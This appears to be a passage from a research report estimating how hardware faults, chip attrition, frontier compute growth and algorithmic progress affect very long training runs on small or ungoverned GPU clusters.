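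Automatic restarts succeeded in only four of 12 attempted recoveries, mostly because restarting does not fix a software or network problem. One job failed 30 times in a row. On another occasion, staff replaced some hardware without renewing a software licence, and the job went hours without the 60 servers it needed. Failed restarts took about 35 hours, or 2.7% of the total training time.

Training jobs occupied the cluster for 96.6% of the period. Repeated work, loading and failed restarts bring the total time lost to between 6% and 9%, depending on how much these categories overlap. At that rate, a run that should take 18 months would take five to eight weeks longer (own arithmetic).

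An ungoverned owner might not manage as well, since the Korean project had a lot of help and someone running smuggled chips can't ask Nvidia for support. Early on, the job took more than eight hours to start because 60 servers were flooding the storage system with small requests, a problem that hadn't appeared in tests on two to four servers. Engineers from five organisations, including Nvidia and the storage supplier, had to combine their measurements to find the cause. They then cut the start-up time to under eight minutes.

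Even so, a public project with fairly basic procedures has kept a much longer run going. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a 40-billion-parameter model in training on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Spain. Its developers estimated that training would take about 215 days in total on 512 to 2,048 chips. They said hardware failures had lengthened training only slightly, although the machine was new and someone had to resubmit the job by hand after every error. They gave no figure for the delay, and the run was not yet finished. They also changed the number of chips several times because other users needed the machine, so an owner who loses a few servers can probably continue training on the rest.

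### Why the rates differ so much

The highest rate in the table is five times the lowest, partly because the sources count interruptions differently. Lablup counts 23 stops using data from the training software but 17 failures using data from the hardware monitors, and operators started some of the 23 stops themselves. Wan and colleagues write that Llama 3 had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that figure matches the rate for all 466 interruptions, including 47 planned ones (own arithmetic).

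New clusters contain more faulty parts, and Epoch AI notes that hardware usually goes through a break-in period with more failures. A few bad machines can also cause much of the trouble. In the Korean cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the cases in which a server was left out of a large job.

The failure rate can change a great deal within one cluster. Over a year, the rate in Meta's first research cluster ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. A driver bug caused many of the failures in late 2023, and faulty network links on a handful of servers caused a spike the next summer. The recorded rate also rose whenever Meta added a new health check, because the check exposed failures that had gone unnoticed.

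The incident rate also depends on what is being trained. ByteDance's one-month run, which trained a sparse model with a lot of custom code, had incidents at about twice the rate of the three-month run, which used a more standard design (own arithmetic).

Operators can lower the rate of interruptions with practice. Faulty processors were the most common cause of interruptions for Llama 3, accounting for 148 of the 419. By the time of the 2026 job they were only the fourth most common, which Salpekar and colleagues credit to fixing specific faults and aggressively removing malfunctioning chips. Operators without good tools and experience can lose much of their training time to failures. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a survey of training reports which found that Meta spent 56% of the training time for an earlier model, OPT-175B, dealing with failures.

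An ungoverned cluster would probably have many faults in its first few months, especially if its owner bought the chips from many sources. A long run gives the owner time to find and remove the worst servers. But at ByteDance, failures and slowdowns became more frequent late in runs, partly because engineers had introduced new code and partly, Wan and colleagues write, because prolonged training had made the cluster more vulnerable. ByteDance's longest run lasted three months, so its experience is only weak evidence about a run's second year.

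Some faults slow a job without stopping it. Since all the chips wait for the slowest, one overheating server can slow the entire cluster. Lablup cites a study of jobs on 512 to 1,024 chips in which 59% were affected by slow machines and took 35% longer on average. If that is typical, a small cluster loses more time to slow machines than to outright failures. The loss would show up as low utilisation, which an owner who watched only for stopped jobs might miss.

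### The same work on a small and a large cluster

Suppose one developer trains on 1,024 H100s for 18 months and another on 16,384 for 34 days. Both use about the same number of chip-hours, enough for about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. At Llama 3's fault rate, each run would have about 270 faults. Apart from that fault rate, the figures in this comparison are this report's own calculations.

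The small cluster stops about every 49 hours and the large one about every three hours. If saving a checkpoint pauses training for a minute, the small cluster should save every 77 minutes and will lose 2.6% of its time, while the large cluster should save every 19 minutes and will lose 10.5%. Both have to redo some work after each of the 270 faults, but a stop on the large cluster idles 16 times as many chips.

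A one-minute pause is a cautious assumption. ByteDance copies checkpoints into the memory of other servers while training continues, and in tests this paused each step for at most 0.04 seconds. ByteDance could save after every step and slow training by less than 1%. If the two clusters could save this quickly, neither would lose much time to checkpoints or repeated work.

Restarts also take up less of the small cluster's time. At ten minutes each, they would take up 0.3% of it, compared with about 5% for the large cluster. Some of the work in a restart takes longer with more chips. In Meta's tests, setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with about 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. At 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to ten minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. They raised this to 80%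 by dividing the cluster into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so that one group can restart while the others continue.

The owner of a small cluster therefore has little to fear from the number of faults, but could lose a lot of time by reacting slowly. The table shows the share of calendar time lost on 1,024 chips with one-minute saves at the best interval. The columns use the failure rates of Llama 3, Solar Open and the pessimistic case from Meta's research cluster:

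| Average time to get running again | A stop every 50 hours | A stop every 26 hours | A stop every 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3% | 4% | 8% |
| 33 minutes | 4% | 6% | 13% |
| 3.3 hours | 9% | 14% | 34% |
| 24 hours | 34% | 50% | 77% |

If a run stopped every 26 hours and each stop caused three hours of downtime, ten months of training would take nearly 12 months. If each repair took a full day, the training would take 20 months. A secret project may well struggle to keep skilled people on call around the clock for two years, since every extra person who knows about the cluster could reveal it.

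### Faults that nobody notices

Sometimes a damaged chip returns a wrong number and keeps running, which engineers call silent data corruption. This is worse than a crash in one respect, because the errors enter the model's weights and then every checkpoint saved afterwards.

Silent corruption is rare but recurs. Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to it. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's estimate that it occurred every week or two during the training of the Gemini models. In Meta's 2026 job, silent corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. At the rates in Meta's two jobs, the 18-month run on 1,024 chips would have between four and nine detected events of this kind (own arithmetic), plus an unknown number of undetected ones.

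*TrainSDC* (2026) notes that larger clusters and longer runs both raise the chance of corruption. For the same total of chip-hours, the expected number of events is about the same, but the outcome is less predictable on a small cluster. Meta traced its 37 interruptions to seven servers out of roughly 4,000. A cluster of 128 servers would have about a one-in-five chance of containing such a server over the same period, and a higher chance over 18 months as new defects develop. That server would handle 1/128 of every batch, compared with 1/2,048 on the large cluster (own arithmetic), so its errors would have more influence on the model.

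It is uncertain how much harm this does. Tyagi and colleagues simulated a permanent defect in one of 16 chips and trained two small language models 7,664 times, varying the type of fault and how often it occurred. Depending on the number format, 57% to 76% of the runs produced a model that predicted text as well as one trained on a healthy cluster. Faults that occurred in 1% of steps or fewer had no measurable effect on prediction.

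In other runs, the model's error rose slowly without triggering any alarm. Sometimes the error looked normal while the weights drifted steadily from where they should have been, and some of the resulting models did worse on reading tests. Tyagi and colleagues warn that short experiments would miss this kind of drift. The larger of their two models had only 355 million parameters and was more prone to silent damage than the smaller one, so the results may understate the risk to a model a thousand times the size that trains for years.

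Operators have several ways to catch corruption, but none catches every case. Watching for sudden jumps in the model's error finds the most obvious cases. Nvidia's diagnostic tool finds about 70% of affected machines in ByteDance's clusters. When the tool finds nothing, ByteDance divides the machines into groups and has each group repeat a scaled-down version of the job, then regroups the machines and repeats the test. The faulty machine is the one that was in the failing group both times. Only about 1% of the failures in 19 large jobs needed this procedure.

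To find faulty servers, Meta has servers run identical training steps with all randomness switched off and compares the results. A server whose results differ from the others' is suspect. Meta's investigations still took from several hours to several days. In one, engineers found that 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped to enormous values, and traced the problem to the server that caused it.

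Researchers are also trying to repair the damage as it happens. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) flag suspicious weight updates and redo the latest step. This method worked on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. With the method in *TrainSDC*, results stayed close to those of fault-free training when faults were rare, and training still converged when faults were frequent enough to make an unprotected run diverge.

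A patient owner could take the whole cluster offline for eight hours of tests each month and lose only about 1% of the time. The owner would also need to keep old checkpoints, because the only sure way to remove corruption is to go back to a copy from before it began. Solar Open's checkpoints took up about 1.3 terabytes each, so saving one a week for 18 months would fill roughly 100 terabytes, a twentieth of that cluster's storage (own arithmetic). Without regular tests, an owner could find out in month 12 that a server had been corrupting the model since month nine, and would have to choose between losing three months of training and keeping a model of unknown quality.

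### How bad faults would have to get

Interruptions slow a long run but do not limit how long it can last. The 1,024-chip cluster would lose half its time only if its fault rate were about 55 times Llama 3's with half-hour restarts, or about 12 times with 3.3-hour restarts (own arithmetic). The fault rate in the worst month on Meta's research clusters was less than five times Llama 3's.

The longest run in this evidence is Salamandra's, at an estimated 215 days, and a cluster in its third year could behave differently. The calculation also assumes that somebody repairs or replaces each broken server. *ReviveMoE* reports that 2% to 5% of IBM's hardware failed every month, and that the manufacturer often had to repair it.

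## Chips that wear out and fall behind

Hardware faults do little harm to a long run if somebody repairs or replaces the broken servers. Restarting the run doesn't fix permanently broken chips, so an owner cut off from the manufacturer may have fewer working chips every month. Chips also fall behind as newer models do the same work faster and more cheaply, which helps competitors pull ahead but doesn't slow a cluster that is already running.

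### How often chips break for good

The IBM failure rate that *ReviveMoE* cites is the rate of server crashes on Vela, a cluster IBM uses to train its own models. According to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024), about 2% of the servers crashed in an average month over two years, and as many as 5% in the worst case. When a server's main memory failed, IBM's staff replaced the part and the server soon returned to service. But two leading causes of crashes were faults in the board that holds the GPUs and in the links between the GPUs. IBM had to remove those systems from the cluster, and the vendor repaired or replaced most of them.

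IBM does not say what share of all crashes needed the vendor. If every crashed server had been lost for good, 62% of the servers would have remained after two years at the average crash rate, and the cluster would have delivered 79% of its full compute over that period (own arithmetic). The actual loss without a vendor would have been smaller.

A longer record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues analysed the lifetimes of its 18,688 GPUs in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020). *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes an average GPU life of about 2.8 years from that study and sets its loss rate at 30% a year.

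A failure rate of 30% a year looks far too high for Titan. *SSH-Net* (2026), a later analysis of the same machine, counts 4,220 first failures among 19,319 GPUs, or 22% over roughly six years. That is about 4% a year, and somewhat more if operators withdrew many GPUs early. At 30% a year, five in six would have failed over the same period (own arithmetic). The 2.8-year average probably covers only the GPUs that failed, not the majority that were still working.

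A modern cluster could still lose 30% a year because of how its servers are built. Titan had one GPU in each node, while an H100 server typically has eight on a shared board. If each chip has a 4% chance of failing per year and the owner has to retire the whole server when one fails, the cluster loses about 27% of its servers in the first year. Over two years it delivers 74% of its full compute, compared with 96% if the owner can keep using the working chips in a server where others have failed (own arithmetic).

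### Old chips and bad batches

Chips that have worked for years seem to fail more often. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) cites industry sources who report rising failure rates among H100s and A100s that have run around the clock for years. They say an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance.

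Taken literally, this makes the chips' age at the start of a run very important, and many ungoverned chips would be old. If failures are spread evenly between the ages of two and five years, a two-year run on new chips loses none of them. A two-year run on chips that are already two years old ends with a third of them still working and delivers 67% of the compute it would have delivered without failures (own arithmetic).

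Memory is one part that wears out gradually. The A100 replaces degraded rows of memory with spare ones, but it can't do this indefinitely. Kokolis and colleagues describe how Meta's research clusters withdraw a server immediately if a replacement fails.

On Titan, manufacturing defects and heat seem to have mattered at least as much as age. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) links the two main types of failure to faulty resistors on the GPU boards. GPUs in the top part of each cabinet failed sooner than those at the bottom, and the original study had linked reliability to how well heat escaped.

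*GATE* says that replacements installed in 2017 lasted much longer than the originals, often more than three years. They cannot have run that long in Titan, because Oak Ridge shut it down in the summer of 2019. The replacements may well have been better, but they did not run there long enough to show how they would have aged.

Titan's GPUs went through three rounds of rework. An owner without access to the manufacturer would have had to keep the defective boards. A cluster bought from a single shipment could have the same defect throughout, so average loss rates are a poor guide to how many GPUs any one small cluster will lose.

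### Repairs without the manufacturer

Nvidia's warranty normally lasts three years, so a lawful buyer can expect replacements for defective chips throughout a two-year run on new hardware. Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, but by July 2025 about a dozen small firms there were repairing them. One repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and tested them in a room with space for 256 servers.

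That firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan per chip, or $1,400 to $2,800. If 30% of an owner's 1,000 chips failed each year and the firm could fix them all, the owner would need about 300 repairs a year, costing at most $840,000 (own arithmetic). A single shop could do those repairs in less than a month. Nvidia told reporters that using restricted products without its support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", which is hard to reconcile with this much repair business.

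So an actor that loses Nvidia's support can still get chips repaired, at least in a country with such a trade. A secret project elsewhere would have more trouble, since it would need its own technicians and parts or have to trust outsiders with its hardware.

IBM keeps about 10% of Vela's servers in reserve so that a job can always restart on the same number of chips, and refills the reserve with repaired or new machines. An owner who cannot refill a reserve gets more compute by using every chip from the start and continuing the job on fewer chips as some fail. At a loss rate of 5% a year, this delivers 95% of the full compute over two years, while holding back a tenth of the chips delivers 90% (own arithmetic).

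An owner short of chips may also be tempted to keep damaged servers running, which can be worse than losing them. On Vela, one server with a faulty power card slowed a 768-chip job almost threefold until engineers removed it.

### Two years without replacements

Suppose that a fixed proportion of the surviving chips breaks each year, at a rate λ, and that nobody replaces them. A run of L years then delivers this share of the compute it would have delivered with no losses:

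share delivered = (1 − e^(−λL)) ÷ (λL)

The table applies the formula to 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation (own arithmetic). The fourth column shows how long the cluster needs to do the work that would take two years without losses. The last shows the total it could perform if it ran until the final chip broke:

| Loss rate per year | Chips left after two years | Compute delivered in two years | Time to finish two years' work | Most the cluster could ever do |
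|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 95% | 2.1 years | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 10% | 82% | 91% | 2.2 years | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 20% | 67% | 82% | 2.6 years | 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 30% | 55% | 75% | 3.1 years | 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

A two-year run is still feasible at the highest of these rates, since it delivers three-quarters of the planned compute. Much longer runs may be impossible. Chips that break at a rate of 30% a year last 3.3 years on average, so 1,000 of them can never do more than 3,300 chip-years of work. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 8,000 chip-years. The owner could finish it in about ten years if the loss rate were 5% a year, but could never finish it at a rate above 12.5%.

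Chip failures hardly change when the owner should start. If methods improve threefold a year and no chips break, the best run length is 11 months. If chips break at a rate of 30% a year, but only while working, the best length falls to just under ten months. If they also break at that rate while idle, it rises to 13 months, because the owner also loses chips while waiting (own arithmetic).

### Old chips keep their speed

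A working H100 performs as many operations per second in its fifth year as in its first, but chips' performance per dollar rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, the price of 1,000 H100s would buy the equivalent of 2,200 two years later (own arithmetic). Individual chips are also getting faster. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, with twice the total computing power. The average chip shipped was therefore about a fifth faster than in the previous quarter (own arithmetic).

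Newer chips also do more work for each unit of electricity, which matters most to companies that are short of power. But this efficiency gives owners of old chips little reason to switch them off, because the old chips' electricity bill is modest. At 700 watts each, 1,000 H100s use about 6 gigawatt-hours a year before cooling, which would cost around $600,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour (own arithmetic).

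Leading developers stop using old chip designs. Epoch AI measured how long after each design's release developers published the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest of its day. For the five designs since Nvidia's V100 that had dropped out of use, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. For earlier designs, the median was 2.6 years. The H100 came out after September 2022, so it is now around the age at which its predecessors dropped out of use. It would be more than six years old by the end of a two-year run that started today.

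Developers outside the top ten have used some designs for longer, in one case for 6.5 years after release. All these figures reflect the choices of organisations that could mostly get newer chips, so they are weak evidence of how long an old chip is useful to someone with no alternative.

Newer chips elsewhere make no difference to an owner with a fixed target. An older report by the think tank CNAS estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about a thousandfold in five years, thanks to better chips and methods. If chips improve 1.35-fold a year, they account for a factor of about 4.5, which leaves a factor of more than 200 for methods (own arithmetic). An owner with old chips misses the gain from newer chips but can still benefit from the larger gain from better methods.

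### How fast the largest runs grow

An owner who wants to match the best models has a much harder task. If training compute at the frontier keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has in recent years, the largest runs will be 11 times bigger after 18 months and 25 times bigger after two years. Ageing hardware explains only a small part of this gap. Replacing every chip after 18 months with the best that the original money would then buy would still leave a sixfold gap (own arithmetic), which comes from bigger budgets and longer runs.

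Growth at this pace may not last. OpenAI's total stock of compute was growing only about 2.2-fold a year in mid-2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI expected that leading companies could keep up fivefold yearly growth in training runs for another one or two years by using a larger share of their chips for those runs. If final runs start with a tenth of a company's compute, at these growth rates they would need all of it in less than three years (own arithmetic).

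After that, training runs can grow only as fast as the stock of chips, which becomes harder to expand. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the time between planning a model and releasing it. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A new data centre usually takes one to two years, and a new chip factory four to five. Investors are also likely to want evidence of returns before they pay for the next tenfold increase.

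Leading companies can also increase their compute for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have been increasing their compute faster than the world total. Together with xAI, they used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so using all of it would multiply their combined compute by five at most (own arithmetic).

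### Checking the trend against Anthropic's figures

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so most growth rates for the frontier come from outside estimates. Anthropic provided a rare check on 4 December 2026, when *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented the company's record of pre-training loss, which measures how well its models predict text before reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same ceiling as McCandlish, 10^26 FLOP, for most of the year's Claude models. According to IT之家, McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude.

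These figures are well below the trend for the largest runs. *GATE* assumes that the largest run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Fivefold annual growth from the central figure gives 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2026 and 1.25 × 10^27 at the end of that year (own arithmetic).

However, Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so a few could be much larger. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos, quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess, based on the company's total supply of compute, that this model took around 10^27 FLOP. That would put it close to the trend. Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0 is lower, at 3 × 10^26. But in the same thread on backslashN's page, Nesov expects about 1.5 × 10^27, five times as much, for a larger model whose pre-training Anthropic has delayed to January 2027.

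Nesov also cut an earlier estimate for the Opus 4 models from about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to 25,000. Corrections like this change the estimated growth rate only if the factor by which estimates are off has changed over time. If outsiders had always overestimated by the same factor, the largest runs would be smaller than people thought but still growing fivefold a year. If estimates were accurate two years ago and are four times too high now, true growth has been 2.5-fold a year.

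The table shows how far the largest runs would pull ahead of a cluster that stays the same size (own arithmetic):

| Yearly growth in the largest runs | Basis | Gap after 18 months | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Recent trend | 11 times | 25 times |
| 3.2-fold | Recent trend if runs stop getting longer | 5.7 times | 10 times |
| 2.5-fold | Recent trend if current estimates are four times too high | 4.0 times | 6.3 times |
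| 2.2-fold | OpenAI's total compute in mid-2025 | 3.3 times | 4.8 times |

Fivefold growth is still a reasonable assumption for the largest runs, though probably near the top of the plausible range for the next two years. Anthropic's figures are more relevant to a small cluster's starting point, since 1,000 H100s could reach about a quarter of the 10^26 ceiling in two years, even if 5% of them were lost each year (own arithmetic).

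Gaps in compute are also becoming a less reliable guide to gaps in ability. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Losses are only roughly comparable between the two companies, because they measure them on different data. Still, these models improved through reinforcement learning with little or no help from better pre-training. McCandlish expects abilities to improve faster still as AI does more of the research into methods, even if training runs hardly grow.

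## Training methods that go out of date during the run

An H100 keeps its speed for years, but training methods go out of date as researchers find better ones. If 1,000 H100s train for two years with the methods chosen on the first day, while methods elsewhere become three times as compute-efficient each year, a new run started on the last day could match the result with a ninth of the compute. The same 1,000 chips would finish that run in less than three months (own arithmetic).

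The true rate may be well above or below threefold, particularly for a small cluster. Most owners could also change some of their methods during the two years.

### How researchers measure progress in methods

Researchers measure algorithmic progress indirectly. They compare models from different years and credit better methods and data with any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. Epoch AI's essay on the subject describes two ways to do this. Some researchers pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with the least compute, and measure how fast that minimum falls. Others fit an equation that relates compute, ability and release date across many models.

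In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted an equation of this kind to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on tests of how well models predict text. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year (interval 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, own arithmetic), often rounded to threefold.

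The interval now looks too narrow. With updated data it runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, according to the Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study. Ho concedes that the equation wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. A critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

The newer sixfold estimate comes from Ho and colleagues' 2025 study, which looks at what models can do instead of how well they predict text. It combines results from 38 benchmarks into a single score for each of 179 models and assumes that:

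ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much ability extra compute adds, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. To find k, the researchers used three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family differ in compute but share methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

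The first two Llama families would give fivefold and fourfold on their own. Llama 3.1 would give twentyfold, which the researchers found suspicious but had no strong reason to exclude. When they instead followed the models with the best methods, whatever their size, rather than the most capable ones, they got ninefold, with a range from threefold to 40-fold. The ninefold figure may be more relevant to a frozen run, since anyone starting a new run on the frozen run's last day could use the best methods then available.

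How fast training methods improve also depends on the level of ability being measured. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, the study behind the original calculation of the longest worthwhile run, used the accuracy of one 2012 network as its benchmark. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on an image-recognition test halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every three weeks.

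Estimates of catch-up progress are higher still. Critics of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suspected that a few inefficiently trained models had inflated its results. Scher replied that, for some ability levels without those models, the training compute needed still falls 16-fold to 26-fold a year. One critic accepted that range as reasonable, if slightly high.

Progress may also have sped up since these studies. OpenAI recently published how well 13 of its models, before reinforcement learning, predicted a fixed sample of the company's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 until then. Larger training runs and better methods both reduce this error, so the data don't measure the rate of progress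 in methods alone.

### Whether small runs gain as much

Gundlach and colleagues found much slower progress in small runs, mainly because the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows with compute. Epoch AI reports that in their experiments a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If a future method depended on scale as strongly, an owner with a twentieth of a leading developer's compute would get roughly a third of the gain (own arithmetic). For example, a method that made the leader's run 12 times as efficient would make the owner's about four times as efficient.

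By contrast, changes to optimisers and to the smaller components of a transformer helped about equally at every size that Gundlach and colleagues tested, though few helped much. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted efficiency for a modern transformer of 21.7 times that of an LSTM at small scale, but the measured figure was 7.9. An owner who adopts ten published improvements should therefore expect less than the product of their reported gains.

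Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran somewhat larger experiments, using up to 10^19 operations. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public collection of training text, then trained models with combinations of the two. Efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year. Over the whole period, better text contributed a factor of 12 and better recipes a factor of 3.7.

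They warn that their figure misses many gains. They tested the models on fairly easy questions and left out synthetic data, better tokenisers and anything that helps only at larger scale. They also suspect that selecting text carefully helps small models more than large ones, which would make their figure for data too high for a big run.

A thousand H100s are few by the standards of leading companies, but in two years they could perform about 2,000 times the operations in the 2023 training budget for which Gundlach and colleagues estimate 2.1-fold yearly progress (own arithmetic). The chips' owner would get far more from scale-dependent methods than the small experiments suggest, but less than a company whose runs keep growing.

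Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their own progress every few months, and argues that, if so, scale dependence distorts forecasts only slightly. The academic estimates are more vulnerable to this distortion because they cover many years, during which training runs grew enormously.

The table shows what each estimate implies for a two-year run with frozen methods (last column own arithmetic):

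| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Range | Compute a new run would need to match the frozen one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small runs | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 | 41% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold | Not given | 23% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 | 13% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 2.8% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, best methods | 9-fold | 3 to 40 | 1.2% |
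| Epoch AI's guess, all training stages | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 1% |

Threefold is a reasonable working figure for pre-training on a cluster this size. The higher estimates include at least some improvements to later stages of training, which an owner can often adopt at the end of a run.

### What an owner can change during a run

Training data is the easiest thing to change, because the network does not depend on any particular collection of text. Patel and Han found that gains from data and from recipes were mostly independent, so newer text also helps an older recipe. In their experiments, keeping an old recipe led to a 1.24-fold loss a year, and keeping old data led to a 1.51-fold loss. An owner who updated only the data would avoid the larger loss but could not recover the chip time already used on worse text.

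Developers can also change the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, at any time during training. They usually lower it towards the end, when large steps stop helping. In a multi-year run with no fixed end date, lowering it too early would slow learning for months, so the owner could hold it steady and lower it only after deciding to finish.

Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, is harder because the new rule has to build up its own running averages. The gain is also modest, as Gundlach and colleagues found that a better optimiser improved efficiency less than twofold. Changing the context length, the amount of text the model can process at once, is easier. Developers often begin with short passages and lengthen them late in the run, so the owner can leave this change until near the end.

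The later stages of training offer the largest gains from waiting. Early reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, and Epoch AI estimates that this saves roughly tenfold in compute on some science and mathematics tests. An owner who began pre-training in 2023 could have added this stage in 2025 without changing the network. The essay also cites estimates that individual improvements in the later stages are usually worth a fivefold to 30-fold saving in compute. These stages use chips less fully than pre-training does, so the owner of a small cluster would need to reserve a good deal of time for them.

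The tokeniser, which splits text into the units a model reads, is difficult to replace because each unit has its own learned weights, and a new set of units would make many of those weights useless. However, keeping an old tokeniser sacrifices little efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that better tokenisers improved efficiency by a factor of 1.68 in total, though they consider the estimate highly uncertain.

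The architecture, or how the network's parts are arranged, is the most serious constraint, because trained weights work only in the arrangement that produced them. How much this matters depends heavily on when the run begins. An architecture chosen in 2016 would have become hopelessly outdated, but one chosen two years later would have aged well. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that somebody still training LSTMs in 2023 would have given up a 352-fold gain by ignoring the transformer. All the scale-independent improvements they count, including sparse models, added only a factor of 2.6 at the same budget.

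Progress in architecture therefore looks more like a small risk of a very large loss than a steady yearly loss. A two-year run would probably miss a few minor improvements, but if a change as important as the transformer arrived, the owner would have to start again.

Smaller changes can still add up. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* examines speedruns, in which people compete to train a small model to a set standard as fast as possible. Architectural changes appear to have contributed the most to the speedups, even though that category excludes anything as large as the move to transformers.

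### How OpenAI altered a model for ten months

OpenAI Five shows that even the architecture can change somewhat during a run. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* dates the run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, but only 180 of those days went into training the final system. Restarts and abandoned changes took up the rest, nearly 40% of the calendar time (own arithmetic).

The network grew from 43 million parameters to 158 million. Most of the growth came in one step in August 2018, when the team doubled the width of the network's central component, an LSTM. Parameters added this way start out untrained, and their random output can wreck what the rest of the network has learned.

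When adding units to an ordinary layer, the team gave them random incoming connections and set their outgoing connections to zero, so the enlarged network at first behaved exactly like the old one. Training then adjusted the zeros wherever the new units proved useful. This method does not work for an LSTM, because an LSTM feeds its output back into itself. There, the team gave the new connections small random values, as large as possible without noticeably reducing the system's skill.

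After an operation, the team set the learning rate to zero for several hours so that the optimiser's running averages could adjust. It gradually raised the share of practice games that included new abilities from none to all, and went back if the system began to play worse. Some operations still failed. The team also could not remove most parts of the network without changing its behaviour, so it left obsolete inputs in place and gave them constant values.

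The two-month retraining from scratch showed how much extra compute all this had taken. It used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, compared with 6.7 × 10^22 for the long run (own conversion). The retrained system won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped it.

OpenAI needed the long run to work out many of its methods, but an owner who gets new methods from other developers doesn't have that reason to continue a run. If a fresh run would take a fifth of the compute and produce a better model, the owner should restart, even a year into a two-year run.

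The comparison is only a rough guide to language models. Counting only updates to the weights, 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could do the long run's total computation in two days (own arithmetic).

Growing a model could still be useful to an owner who does not know how long a run will last. Under Chinchilla's rule, a two-year run should produce a model about 2.8 times as large as one from a three-month run on the same chips (own arithmetic). The owner could train a smaller model first and enlarge it if the cluster remained undisturbed. OpenAI enlarged its network by more than a factor of 2.8 in a single step, but its paper leaves to future research how to continue long runs without harming the final result.

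Continuing to train a finished model without changing its architecture is less risky. *Olmo 3*, for example, reports that extending reinforcement learning by three weeks produced a stronger model.

### How much updating saves

A simple model shows what these options are worth. Let g_f be the growth rate of methods that the owner cannot change during the run, and g_u the growth rate of those that the owner can adopt as they appear. Suppose that each new method improves only the training done after its adoption. At the end of a run of length L, a fresh run could match it with this share of its compute:

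share = e^(−g_f × L) × (1 − e^(−g_u × L)) ÷ (g_u × L)

In the experiments by Patel and Han, recipes accounted for about a third of yearly progress on a logarithmic scale. If the same split applies to threefold progress, and the owner can update only the data, a two-year run gives these results (own arithmetic):

| What the owner updates | Compute a fresh run would need | Time on the same chips |
|---|---|---|
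| Nothing | 11% | 2.7 months |
| Data only | 25% | 6 months |
| Everything | 40% | 9.7 months |

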